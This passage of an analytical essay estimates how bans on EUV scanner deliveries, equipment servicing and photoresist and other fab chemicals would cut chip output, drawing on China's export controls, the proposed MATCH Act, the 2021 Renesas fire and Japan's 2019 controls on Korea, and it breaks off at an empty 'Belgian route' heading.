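AI developers often measure computing capacity by the electrical power that a data center draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Patel estimated how many EUV machines it takes to make one gigawatt's worth of AI chips in a year, using Nvidia's Rubin generation. He began with three kinds of wafer:

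- 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic
- 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometer logic
- 170,000 wafers of memory

A 3-nanometer wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, and about 20 of those exposures use EUV, so the 3-nanometer wafers need 1.1 million EUV exposures. Patel put the total at about 2 million with the other wafers included, which implies around five exposures for each memory wafer. He assumed one machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. That gives about 590,000 exposures a year (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours), so 2 million exposures need 3.4 machines, which he rounded to three and a half.

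The result depends heavily on the hourly rate. ASML rates its current low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, almost three times Patel's figure. At that speed, 1.2 machines would be enough. Fabs don't reach the rated speed on most production layers, partly because many layers need a stronger dose of light than the rating assumes, and the installed base includes older, slower machines. The number of machines needed from today's fleet is probably between the two estimates. It will also change with each generation of chip, because designers change how much logic and memory goes into a gigawatt.

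At Patel's prices, three and a half EUV scanners cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $50 billion. The scanners are therefore another input whose importance has little to do with its share of the total cost.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a halt in EUV deliveries would reduce chip output. Adding 65 machines to the middle of Patel's range gives a fleet of about 340 at the end of 2026. If deliveries stopped then, the fleet would be 20% smaller after one year than it would otherwise have been (340 machines instead of about 425) and 36% smaller after two (340 instead of about 535). At three and a half machines per gigawatt, the 195 machines missing after two years could have made chips for another 56 gigawatts a year if they had made only AI chips. Phones and computers need EUV too, so the loss to AI would be smaller unless AI companies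 outbid everyone else.

Upgrades to installed machines could recover part of this. The NXE:3800E handles 37% more wafers an hour than the model before it, and ASML has used field upgrades to bring early units up to full speed. If upgrades made a fleet of 340 machines 10% faster on average, the gain would equal 34 new machines, about half of what ASML can build in 2026. Chipmakers are already buying many such upgrades, which helped raise ASML's revenue from service and upgrades to €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, above its forecast. A ban on new machines that still allowed upgrades would therefore take longer to reduce chip output than the number of machines suggests.

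### Why the newest processes feel a cut first

A new process starts with few machines and grows fast, so it depends more on deliveries than an older one does. Suppose fabs have enough uninstalled machines for six months of growth, as in the earlier example, and retire none. Two years after deliveries stop, an older process that would have grown by 5% a year is 7% smaller than it would have been, while a new process that would have grown by 60% a year is 51% smaller.

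Moving machines over from older processes would not make up the shortfall. Newer chips need more exposures per wafer, so the same scanners can process fewer wafers. For example, a set of scanners that prints 100,000 wafers a month for a 28-nanometer process, at 45 exposures per wafer, would print only about 64,000 a month for a 3-nanometer process at 70 exposures per wafer, even if every scanner could print every layer.

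In practice, DUV scanners can't print the 20 finest layers in a single exposure. A fab without EUV has to split each of these layers into two or more patterns and print them one after another, a method called multiple patterning. If each of the 20 layers took three DUV exposures, the total would rise to 110 exposures per wafer and output would drop to about 41,000 wafers a month. The number of usable chips would probably fall further, because every added step is another chance to misalign a pattern or introduce a defect.

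According to SemiAnalysis, splitting one pattern into two exposures doubles both the lithography cost for that layer and the work of many other tools, since the fab has to repeat steps such as deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. A fab that lost access to EUV scanners would therefore have to buy more etchers and deposition machines to maintain its output. A ban on all three types of machine at once would do more damage than the effects of separate bans added together.

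New generations of chips may also need High-NA EUV scanners, which no chipmaker yet owns in quantity. ASML expects chipmakers to start using them in volume production in 2027. By the end of 2025, its customers had exposed more than 400,000 wafers on them, largely for development. If deliveries stopped now, chipmakers that had designed a process around these scanners would have to delay it or go back to multiple patterning with ordinary EUV.

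Chipmakers could respond by making AI chips on older processes. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when it appeared in 2020, was made on a 7-nanometer process. Patel thought companies might return to such processes if computing power became scarce enough, but he doubted they would do so on a large scale. Newer chips outperform older ones by more than the difference in arithmetic speed, so a 7-nanometer replacement would need far more silicon and electricity to do the same work.

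### China under successive bans

China is the main example of what happens when a country loses access to new machines. ASML has been unable to sell EUV scanners there since 2019. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of American equipment for making advanced logic and memory chips in China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls in 2023, and later rounds added more types of machine. The Dutch government first required licenses for immersion DUV scanners, the most capable type below EUV, and extended its licensing rules to some measurement and inspection systems in January 2025.

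China's advanced production grew after these bans. In August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. TrendForce's *ASML Might Not Be Able to Provide Advanced Chipmaking Maintenance Services* (2024) cited a press report that SMIC seemed able to make 5-nanometer chips for Huawei on older DUV scanners. TSMC had begun using EUV to mass-produce 5-nanometer chips in 2020.

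SMIC's output of these chips is much less certain, because the company doesn't publish its output by process. Chinese chipmakers were still expanding in 2026, however. According to reports that TrendForce collected, SMIC was keeping its equipment spending above $8 billion for the year, the memory maker CXMT planned to add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and YMTC, which makes flash memory, was building the third phase of its fab. SMIC's budget covers older processes as well as new ones, so it is only weak evidence about advanced logic chips.

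Much equipment still reached China despite the bans. China bought 36.5% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than any other country. Chinese toolmakers met only about 23% of the country's demand, so foreign companies must have supplied most of the rest. According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, a German news report, ASML could still sell China some machines as late as October 2025, including the NXT:1980Di. That immersion scanner can print 7-nanometer chips with multiple patterning.

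Chinese companies also bought heavily while they still could. China accounted for 49% of ASML's lithography revenue in the second quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware put China's share of ASML's systems, by unit, at 41% for 2024 and 33% for 2025. Those shares come to roughly 170 of the 418 lithography machines ASML sold in 2024 and 110 of the 327 it sold in 2025. Taipei Times (2025) reported in October that ASML expected its sales to China to fall significantly in 2026.

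ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, rejected the idea that this was stockpiling because the machines the company ships are in chip factories, according to Parameter, a financial news site. Fabs could still have bought machines a year or two before they would otherwise have needed them. Buying early would delay the effect of a later ban much as stockpiling would, because a chipmaker that has installed two years' worth of machines in one year can fall behind its original growth path only after the second year. It would also be hard to distinguish a drop in 2026 sales caused by early buying from one caused by the controls.

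The Chinese record fits the prediction that losing new machines doesn't reduce current output. It is much weaker evidence of how large the gap grows, since that depends on how much China would have produced with unrestricted access to EUV. China probably lost a good deal of potential output at the leading edge, where SMIC needs more exposures, etching and machine time for every wafer. The loss may have been small at older processes, where Chinese companies could still buy most types of equipment.

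Domestic machines could narrow the gap over time. Chinese etchers and deposition machines are now available slightly sooner than foreign ones, and the long delivery times for foreign machines give fabs another reason to qualify Chinese ones. Lithography will take longer, though Patel thought China might have some EUV machines by the end of the decade. Until then, Chinese fabs will depend heavily on the scanners they already have, which need parts and servicing from abroad.

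### When a fire destroys machines in use

Losing even a few working machines can stop a fab at once. On March 19, 2021, a plating machine caught fire at Renesas's Naka factory in Japan, which makes chips for cars and other products (Evertiq, *It will take Renesas 100 days to get back on track*, 2021). The fire burned about 600 square meters, or 5% of the first-floor clean room. Renesas initially counted 11 destroyed machines, about 2% of those in the building (SemiMedia, 2021).

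All production in the building stopped for 29 days. The fire had spread soot and damaged the air conditioning and the supply of pure water, which every other machine needed. Workers had to reinforce beams, clean the room and replace air filters before anyone could process a wafer. Renesas found that about three quarters of the unfinished wafers were undamaged, so customers could still expect some chips from work begun before the fire.

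| Date in 2021 | Days since the fire | State of the fab |
|---|---|---|
| March 19 | 0 | Production stops |
| April 17 | 29 | Production restarts |
| May 27 | 69 | Last replacement machine arrives |
| May 31 | 73 | Capacity at 88% of the level before the fire |
| June 24 | 97 | Production back to 100% |

Two days after the restart, Renesas's chief executive expected to have half the capacity back by the end of April and all of it by the end of May, according to AutoTechInsight's *Renesas expects to restore full operational capacity at fire-hit plant in Japan*. Production did not return to its previous level until the evening of June 24, according to Renesas's *UPDATE 10* (2021). An earlier company estimate of 100 days for the full recovery was almost exactly right.

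If capacity reached half by the end of April and rose steadily between the known dates, the Naka fab lost about 50 days of normal production, on top of the ruined wafers. A machine that is the only one of its kind on the line can halt every product that needs it, so the first few replacements may restore much more than a proportional share of output, and the last ones less. The fab was already at 88% four days after the final machine arrived, too soon for that machine to have contributed much.

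That last delivery, a polishing machine, came less than ten weeks after the fire. An ordinary order would probably have taken much longer, since the industry was expanding and buyers of some machines were waiting up to 18 months by the following spring. Renesas had unusual help from its partner companies, toolmakers, material suppliers and builders, which sent as many as 1,600 people a day (Renesas, 2021). Carmakers were already short of chips, so they had a strong reason to want the fab running again. The toolmakers probably gave Renesas machines that were in stock or nearly finished for other customers, who then waited a little longer.

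Such favors work for a dozen machines of common types. If a disaster destroyed several large fabs at once, toolmakers would have far too few finished machines to divert. EUV scanners would be even harder to divert, because ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 is already below demand. Any scanner sent to a damaged fab would have to come from another chipmaker's expansion.

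## Spare parts and servicing for installed machines

Chipmaking machines last for decades because people keep repairing them, and Powers credits refurbishment for the long lives of ASML's older scanners. A fab can maintain its output without buying new machines, but it will eventually lose some of that output if it can't get parts and servicing. How soon this happens now matters politically because a bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop Dutch and Japanese companies from servicing many of the machines they have sold to China.

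### What wears out

In a DUV scanner's laser, electric discharges through a gas mixture produce ultraviolet light. Each discharge slightly erodes the electrodes, so the laser needs fresh gas from time to time and a new discharge chamber after tens of billions of pulses. Lasers for immersion scanners can fire 6,000 times a second. At that rate, a chamber that could handle 60 billion pulses would last just under a year if the laser fired for a total of eight hours a day.

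The rest of the scanner wears more slowly. Ultraviolet light gradually degrades the lenses and mirrors. The stage starts and stops many times for each wafer it carries, which strains its cables and hoses. Immersion scanners also hold a film of pure water between the lens and the wafer, and engineers have to keep the parts around it clean and free of leaks. EUV scanners make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and the tin slowly coats the mirror that collects the light.

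Scanners also need regular calibration. Engineers expose test wafers, measure how far each pattern is from its intended position, and enter corrections in the machine's software. Without calibration, a scanner keeps printing, but its layers drift out of alignment and fewer of the chips work, so a fab can lose output well before any machine stops.

An etch chamber needs new parts more often, because the plasma that etches the wafer also erodes the chamber. A silicon ring around the wafer thins, typically within weeks or months, until the wafer's edge no longer etches correctly. Residue builds up on the walls until flakes of it fall on the wafers. Technicians then open the chamber, clean it, replace the ring, liners and seals, and run test wafers before production resumes. Vacuum pumps and the power supplies that energize the plasma also fail. These jobs are fairly simple, and a large fab usually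 has other chambers that can do the same step.

Toolmakers do much of the servicing themselves. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff in fabs to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace parts. ChinaTalk's older article *Lithography* reports that immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance, and much longer before they need a spare part.

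Both descriptions can be true, because even reliable machines keep engineers busy when there are hundreds of them. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), whose pseudonymous author reports 30 years of work in lithography, estimates that 350 immersion scanners are operating in China. If each broke down twice a year, there would be about two breakdowns a day.

How long a fab waits for parts matters as much as how often its machines break down. A scanner that runs for six months between failures and takes a day to repair is out of action 0.5% of the time. If the fab waits two weeks for each part, downtime rises to 7%. Toolmakers therefore keep parts close to their customers. According to TechPowerUp, ASML had about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines installed in China in late 2023, along with 12 warehouses and more than 1,600 employees there. Under a servicing ban, fabs could not get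 the parts in those warehouses.

### How fast a fleet runs down

In a simple model, a fab has 100 identical machines, 100 spare parts and no outside support. Each machine has two critical failures a year, which stop it until someone replaces a part. The machines therefore use 200 parts a year, so the spares keep them all running for six months.

Once repairs stop, six months after the cut, every failure stops a machine for good. If failures happen at random at a rate of λ per machine per year, the share of machines still running after t years without repairs is e^(−λt). At two failures per machine per year, half a year without repairs leaves e^(−1), or 37%, so 37 of the 100 machines are still running a year after the cut. That falls to 14 after 18 months and 5 after two years. The fleet's total output after the cut is about what it would make in one normal year, and half of it comes in the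 first six months.

The formula assumes that failures are unrelated to age. If the machines were all installed at the same time, parts that wear out on schedule would fail closer together, and output would drop more abruptly.

The spares also have to match the parts that fail. If half of all failures involve the same part and only ten of the 100 spares are for it, those ten last about five weeks.

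A fab can repair some failed machines with parts from others, since a machine with a failed laser still has a working pump. If ten machines each fail because of a different part, the fab can take nine good parts from one and repair the other nine, so it loses only one machine. If ten kinds of part fail equally often, this slows the decline to a tenth of the rate without reused parts, and about 90 machines are still running after a year. The real number would be a little lower, because chance makes some parts fail more often than others.

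Taking parts from broken machines works much less well when failures are concentrated in one part. If half of all failures involve the same part, the fab soon has broken machines that all lack it, and only 61 machines are running after a year. Moving a part also takes skilled work, and the repaired machine needs calibration.

If independent suppliers can provide replacements for half of the parts that fail, the fab uses only 100 of its own spares a year. Its stock then lasts 12 months instead of six, and 61 machines are still running after 18 months.

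**Lower utilization.** If failures depend only on use, running every machine half as much halves them. Spares that would have lasted six months then last a year, but output drops by half immediately. The fab makes the same total number of chips as it would at full use, spread over a longer period. This makes sense if it expects deliveries to resume or wants to keep some machines available for its most valuable chips. If parts also age while the machines are idle, the fab makes fewer chips in total.

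The table gives output as a percentage of normal, counted from the day the support ends.

| Response | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 14 | 5 |
| Run every machine half as much | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| Take parts from dead machines; one part causes half of failures | 61 | 37 | 22 |
| Buy half of the parts from other suppliers | 100 | 61 | 37 |
| Take parts from dead machines; ten parts fail equally often | 90 | 82 | 74 |
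| Same, and buy half of each kind of part from other suppliers | 100 | 95 | 90 |

Two years after the same cut in spare parts and servicing, a fab's output could be anywhere from 5% to 90% of normal. This depends far more on the fab's ability to find or make replacements than on its original stock of spares.

### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, had not yet reached volume production of DRAM, the main working memory in computers and phones, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to it in late October 2018. American prosecutors also accused it of stealing trade secrets from Micron, but a US court acquitted it in 2024. Engineers from American toolmakers left within days of the restrictions, and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC suspended its work developing Jinhua's production process.

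Jinhua, which is sometimes cited to show how quickly a fab fails without foreign support, lost several things at once. The engineers' departure did the most immediate damage because they still had many machines to install and tune. An established fab would already have working machines and staff who knew how to run them. Losing deliveries of new machines kept Jinhua from completing its production line but barely reduced its output, because it was producing very little at the time.

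Imported materials ran out more slowly. The Financial Times reported in January 2019 that Jinhua would stop production in March, four to five months after the order, because it was running out of these materials. The fab was processing only small numbers of wafers, so the same stock would have run out much sooner in full production.

The machines were nearly new, so worn-out parts probably contributed little to Jinhua's difficulties. The case is good evidence that a fab can't easily start up without its suppliers, but poor evidence of how long a running fab can continue without them.

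### YMTC and other Chinese fabs

The flash memory maker YMTC is a better test because it was already producing in volume in October 2022, when new US controls led American toolmakers to withdraw their staff. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials still can't service machines in China's advanced fabs, according to ChinaTalk.

Flash memory makers depend heavily on the kinds of machine these companies sell, because they stack hundreds of thin films and then etch deep, narrow holes through them. YMTC therefore lost support for some of its most important equipment.

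YMTC kept producing, later introduced flash chips with more layers, and was still expanding in 2026. SMIC also lost American servicing at its advanced fabs, yet one of them made the phone processor that Huawei began selling ten months later.

These facts rule out the worst case in the table for etching and deposition machines. With two failures a year and no repairs after the first six months, fewer than one machine in a thousand would still be running four years after the cut. YMTC must have found parts and people to install them, or bought other machines. It probably did both, since it could buy Chinese etching and deposition machines, and independent suppliers make many of the simpler wear parts.

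The amount of output YMTC lost is much harder to estimate because good figures for its production after 2022 are lacking. It could have expanded and still lost a lot of output in the first year or two. Its machines may have waited longer for repairs or produced fewer working chips per wafer. A company with state support may also keep a fab open at a cost that would force an unsupported company to close it.

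YMTC's experience is much less informative about lithography. Dutch and Japanese companies were still allowed to service its machines, so it never had to run scanners without ASML's support. No large Chinese fleet of immersion scanners has yet had to run without that support.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The US government has been trying to end this difference between American and allied companies. In April 2024, the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that China had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Three months later, ASML's finance chief confirmed that the company still had employees in Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce.

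Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House and Senate on April 2, 2026. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) sets out the case for it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a draft dated a few days before the bill was introduced, defines servicing broadly to include repair, calibration, installation, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

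The draft would restrict servicing of the most sensitive types of machine, including all immersion scanners, throughout China. It would also restrict servicing of nearly every machine that contains or depends on American technology if the machine is at a fab that makes advanced chips or at any facility connected to companies such as SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong. Existing fabs owned by companies from outside China and the other restricted countries would be exempt.

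Allied governments would have 150 days after enactment to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the United States would impose its own on their companies' exports and services. American officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and the law would expire after five years.

The deadline gives Chinese fabs time to stock up on parts. The 100-machine fab in the model normally buys 200 parts a year. If it bought parts at twice that rate during the 150 days, it would add about 82 spares to its original 100, enough to last 11 months after servicing stopped. Its first machines would then fail for good about 16 months after the law took effect. However, the component shortages of 2026 might prevent suppliers from delivering that many parts. The older ChinaTalk article also predicted that Chinese companies would stockpile key parts before an earlier set of restrictions.

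According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the annual defense bill by October, and a Senate committee had approved another. The MATCH Act became part of the negotiations between the two chambers. In early December, Senator Ruben Gallego thought the act was too broad and might be delayed until the following year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

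The negotiated text, released on December 8, nevertheless included it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, give no details about servicing. They cite Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying the bill is softer than the original but would still block several types of advanced machine China can buy today. The evidence that the servicing provision survived is secondhand. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, cites the South China Morning Post as saying the text still presses allies to stop maintaining machines in Chinese fabs.

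As of December 9, the bill was not yet law. The House could vote on it that week, and the Senate would vote later. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against it, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called it "extremely ill-advised" (ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026)). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had also objected, saying that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed (People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state outlet).

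Even a signed law might not end servicing on schedule. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would carry it out, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). ASML would benefit if the law were not carried out, but American officials would indeed have to write the regulations and decide how strictly to enforce them.

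### Would Chinese scanners stop within a year?

Some experts think all the affected machines would be inoperable within a year, according to ChinaTalk. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* similarly said that ASML's advanced DUV scanners might stop working the year after a ban. The Netherlands went on allowing ASML to service them, so the forecast was never tested. CNAS says more cautiously that experts expect China to struggle to keep its lithography machines running, but gives no timescale or failure data.

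A complete stop within a year requires pessimistic assumptions. For only five machines in 100 to be running after 12 months, critical failures would have to occur at a rate of about three per machine per year, and the fab would need to have no spares, no other suppliers and no parts from dead machines. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the older ChinaTalk article's description of scanners that run for months without maintenance. Its author expected scanners facing the first Dutch restrictions to work "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond", and to become useless only later, for lack of parts.

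Calibration problems could shorten these times. A fab may have a working scanner but be unable to align it well enough for its finest layers. It could then use the scanner for less demanding products, so advanced output would fall first.

ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers locally in China. If the companies left, many of these engineers could work directly for the fabs, probably for higher pay. The House draft would ban further training, but the engineers would keep the knowledge they already have. They would still lose access to the toolmakers' specialists abroad, some of whom travel to China for difficult repairs, and perhaps to ASML's proprietary software and data.

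Parts are the harder problem. Excimer lasers, for example, usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan, and according to the article, the bill is too vague to tell whether these companies could keep delivering them. The House draft seems clearer, since it covers components as well as whole machines and would require a license for almost anything with American content that goes to the listed fabs. Enforcement and what remains of the draft after the negotiations are more uncertain.

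A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply light sources instead. Unauthorized parts makers are common in the industry, and most spare parts fit both restricted and unrestricted scanners, so some parts could reach fabs that aren't allowed to have them. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes Chinese efforts to improve the accuracy, stability and throughput of scanners designed for older processes. People who can upgrade these machines can probably also do some of the repairs, but modifying a scanner while ASML still supports the rest of it is easier than maintaining the whole machine without ASML.

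The evidence that fabs would keep running is therefore strong for etching and deposition, where YMTC lost its American suppliers' support and survived, but weak for lithography. ChinaTalk likewise expects Chinese fabs to keep running, but says that losing the ASML machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

A servicing ban might also help China develop its own scanners. @lithos_graphein argues that once ASML left, Chinese toolmakers would be free to take apart and study a fleet worth more than $25 billion, and could collect operating data that even the fabs can't see now. CNAS has the same concern but argues nearly the opposite, that Chinese engineers already learn from foreign companies' sales and servicing. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither source offers a way to measure them, and a Chinese company could presumably study a few scanners even without a ban.

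How much this matters depends on how soon China could build replacements. The bank UBS expects Chinese immersion scanners to reach volume production within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. @lithos_graphein considers estimates of 2030 too optimistic, arguing that even Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, although they are as good as ASML's.

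A ban seems unlikely to stop most of China's immersion scanners within a year, but quite likely to reduce advanced chip output within two or three. In the model, a fab that takes parts from broken machines still has 41 of its 100 machines running after five years if ten parts fail equally often, but only one if a single part causes half of the failures. How long the scanners last would therefore depend mainly on parts that fail often and that only their current suppliers can make. Lenses are extremely hard to copy, but they rarely fail. The lasers' discharge chambers wear out regularly, so a Chinese supplier of good chambers would keep more scanners running than a Chinese lens maker would.

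## Photoresists and other liquid chemicals

A scanner may run for months between repairs, but every layer it prints requires a fresh coat of photoresist on the wafer. When Japan tightened export controls on photoresist and two other chemicals sold to South Korea in July 2019, Korean fabs reportedly had enough for one to two months.

### What the chemicals do and why fabs don't store more

Photoresist is mostly solvent, with small amounts of polymer and light-sensitive compounds dissolved in it. Each product works with one kind of light. KrF and ArF resists, named after the krypton fluoride and argon fluoride lasers in DUV scanners, can't replace each other or EUV resist, and a fab may use several products of the same type on different layers. Even in cold storage, the ingredients slowly react and can form tiny clumps that can ruin a circuit. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist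 Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) reports that high-end resists last only three to six months, and cites a Taiwanese newspaper's view that this makes stockpiling nearly impossible.

Shelf life rules out a year's reserve of photoresist, but fabs can stock several months' supply of the longer-lasting products. If a resist lasts six months and spends one of them in transit and inspection, a fab that uses its oldest bottles first can hold five months of stock without wasting any. If the resist lasts three months, the limit is two months.

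Hydrogen fluoride dissolves silicon dioxide, which few other chemicals do. Fabs use it as a gas, or mixed with water as hydrofluoric acid, to etch and clean wafers. It keeps well in the right container, but it burns skin, poisons people who absorb it and corrodes glass, so fabs need special tanks and permits to store it. A hydrogen fluoride leak at a chemical plant in Gumi, South Korea, killed five people in 2012. The acid picks up metal from unsuitable pipes and drums. Fabs can't substitute ordinary industrial acid, which contains too many impurities.

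Fabs mix sulfuric acid with hydrogen peroxide to strip off used photoresist. They use so much of both that tank space limits how much they can keep in stock. Sulfuric acid keeps well, but hydrogen peroxide slowly breaks down into water and oxygen.

The main solvents in photoresist are PGME and PGMEA. Fabs also use them as thinner to remove excess resist from wafers, and use isopropyl alcohol to clean and dry wafers. All three are flammable, so fire rules restrict how much a fab can store. EUV lithography needs PGMEA that is at least 99.999% pure, and the purest grades are hard to get from another supplier at short notice.

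Polishing slurry contains particles of silica or ceria suspended in water. The particles gradually clump and then scratch wafers. Freezing can also ruin the slurry. It usually keeps for six months to a year. A large reserve takes up a lot of space because slurry is mostly water.

Chipmakers don't publish how many weeks their stock of each chemical would last. TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026) cites stocks of several weeks to a few months for key materials at major chipmakers, which fits the figure for Korea in 2019.

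### How long a replacement takes

Buying an existing product from a new supplier is much faster than developing one.

| Change | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Using hydrogen fluoride from other suppliers in some steps (Korea, 2019) | About six weeks |
| Using hydrogen fluoride from a newly built Korean plant (2019) | About five months, as planned |
| Requalifying a resist after a change in its raw materials | About a year, or longer for the most advanced processes |
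| Developing a new resist | Up to two years |
| Developing 99.999% pure PGMEA | Four years, before customers finish testing |

Requalification takes a year even if a resist maker only changes where it buys its solvent. A fab with two months of stock could withstand a 17% shortfall over that year without losing output, and a fab with three months of stock could withstand 25%. Fabs might shorten the tests in an emergency if they were willing to risk lower yields.

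The estimate for solvent is based on the experience of Chemtronics, a Korean company. According to KED Global's *Chemtronics readies to produce key solvent for photoresists*, the company was about to mass-produce the purest grade in 2023, four years after starting development, and a major customer was still testing it. Another Korean company, Jaewon, developed its own way of making PGMEA in 2018 and expanded its plant in 2021. KED Global reported that in 2022 Jaewon was still waiting for Korean chipmakers to start using its product for EUV.

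### When bad material is worse than no material

Fabs test new chemicals thoroughly because contaminated material can reduce output more than a missed delivery. In January 2019, TSMC noticed low yields at Fab 14B in Tainan, which made 16- and 12-nanometer chips. A supplier had mishandled one component of a batch of photoresist, and a foreign polymer had formed in the photoresist. TSMC scrapped the affected wafers and estimated it would lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

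TSMC had forecast revenue of about $7.35 billion, so the batch cost it roughly one week of company-wide sales. The 16-nanometer family brought in about a fifth of TSMC's revenue at the time, so the loss equaled about five weeks of that family's sales.

A fab can lose this much because each wafer goes through lithography many times. Suppose a wafer has 48 layers and spends 12 weeks on the line, and so receives photoresist four times a week. If the fab uses a bad resist on every layer for one week, it damages every wafer on the line, or 12 weeks of production. If the resist doesn't arrive and the fab has no stock, it loses only one week of production.

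In practice, a fab uses a given resist on only some layers. If it used the bad resist on a single layer, it would lose one week of wafers, as in the shortage, plus the work already done on them. Engineers can strip off bad resist and print the layer again, but only if they notice the problem before etching. TSMC didn't notice until yields fell, and by then many more wafers had received the same resist.

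TSMC expected to make up most of the lost wafers in the second quarter. Demand was weak in early 2019, so the fab probably had spare capacity that it would not have had in a boom.

### Japan's 2019 controls

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced new controls on exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. From July 4, Japanese companies needed a license for each shipment instead of one license covering many. Japan cited problems with Korea's handling of goods with military uses. News media mostly saw the controls as retaliation for a Korean court ruling that Japanese companies must compensate victims of forced labor during the Second World War.

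Fluorinated polyimide is mainly a display material, so the controls threatened chip fabs mostly by restricting the other two materials. Only three companies, all Japanese, made EUV resist for advanced production at the time, according to Taipei Times.

Shilov (2019), in *Supply of DRAM, NAND & Displays Could Be Disrupted*, reported that reviews could take up to three months, while Korean companies typically held one to two months of these materials. Fabs would have run out and lost one to two months of production if every shipment had waited three months and they had found no other source.

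Two studies used trade records to find out what happened instead. In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) applied a difference-in-differences method to monthly data from January 2018 to May 2021. They compared Japan's exports of each controlled chemical to Korea with its exports of the same chemical to other countries and of related products to Korea. This removes changes that affected a chemical everywhere, such as a fall in world demand, and changes that affected all of Korea's purchases, leaving the estimated effect of the controls.

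Makioka and Zhang estimate that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 (−3.44 in natural logs), and they had still not recovered in 2021. To test whether the drop could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time assuming that Japan had controlled a different product or destination. The real drop was outside the range of most of these placebo results. A second method, which compares the real trade with a weighted mix of similar trade flows, gave similar results. Neither photoresist nor fluorinated polyimide exports showed a comparable fall.

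*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) uses Korean customs data to compare imports from Japan with their average over the previous 18 months.

| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports before the controls | Change in July 2019 | Change, July–December 2019 | Change over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 94% | +92% | −1% | +10% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | +9% | −15% | −17% |
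| Hydrogen fluoride | 43% | −82% | −92% | −88% |

Kim explains these differences with a model of a firm that combines a Japanese input with a similar one from another country. Imports take two weeks to arrive, and the firm can hold stock at a cost. Under the controls, Japan may refuse a future shipment, which gives the firm a reason to stockpile now, but every license also means more paperwork, which gives it a reason to buy elsewhere. A firm that gets nearly all of an input from Japan mostly stockpiles, while a firm with other good sources mostly switches to them.

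Kim uses the number of news articles about the dispute to estimate how likely the firm thought a refusal was, since this can't be observed. The estimate peaks at 44.5% in early August 2019 and falls below 4% by late 2020. With these figures, the model predicts that imports from Japan in July 2019 would rise by 102% for photoresist and 29% for polyimide, and fall by 80% for hydrogen fluoride.

These predictions are close for photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, but Kim's claim that Japan's initial share largely determines the response is weaker than it looks. In one test, Kim assumes that all three chemicals are equally easy to replace and involve equally costly paperwork, so they differ mainly in Japan's share. The model then predicts a fall of only 39% for hydrogen fluoride, less than half the actual fall.

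License delays probably account for much of the difference. Japan approved the first shipments only in August and liquid hydrogen fluoride only in November, although Kim writes that it never enforced any restriction in practice. In July, Korean fabs could not have bought much Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Makioka and Zhang note that Japan reviewed this chemical more strictly because it can help make chemical weapons.

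Japan's controls covered only EUV resist and a few other types of photoresist, which made up less than 1% of the trade category by weight. During the surge in photoresist imports, Korean companies must therefore have stockpiled mainly types that were still unrestricted, in case Japan extended the controls. They also stockpiled other materials. Taipei Times reported in August 2019 that they were asking Japanese suppliers for early deliveries of silicon wafers and polishing slurries, and Kim found jumps in imports of phosphoric acid and scouring pastes.

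The extra photoresist bought in July equaled about four weeks of normal imports. A fab that had started with one to two months of stock would then have had two to three. Imports soon fell well below normal as companies used up the excess, so total imports for the second half of the year were almost exactly normal.

### The Belgian route

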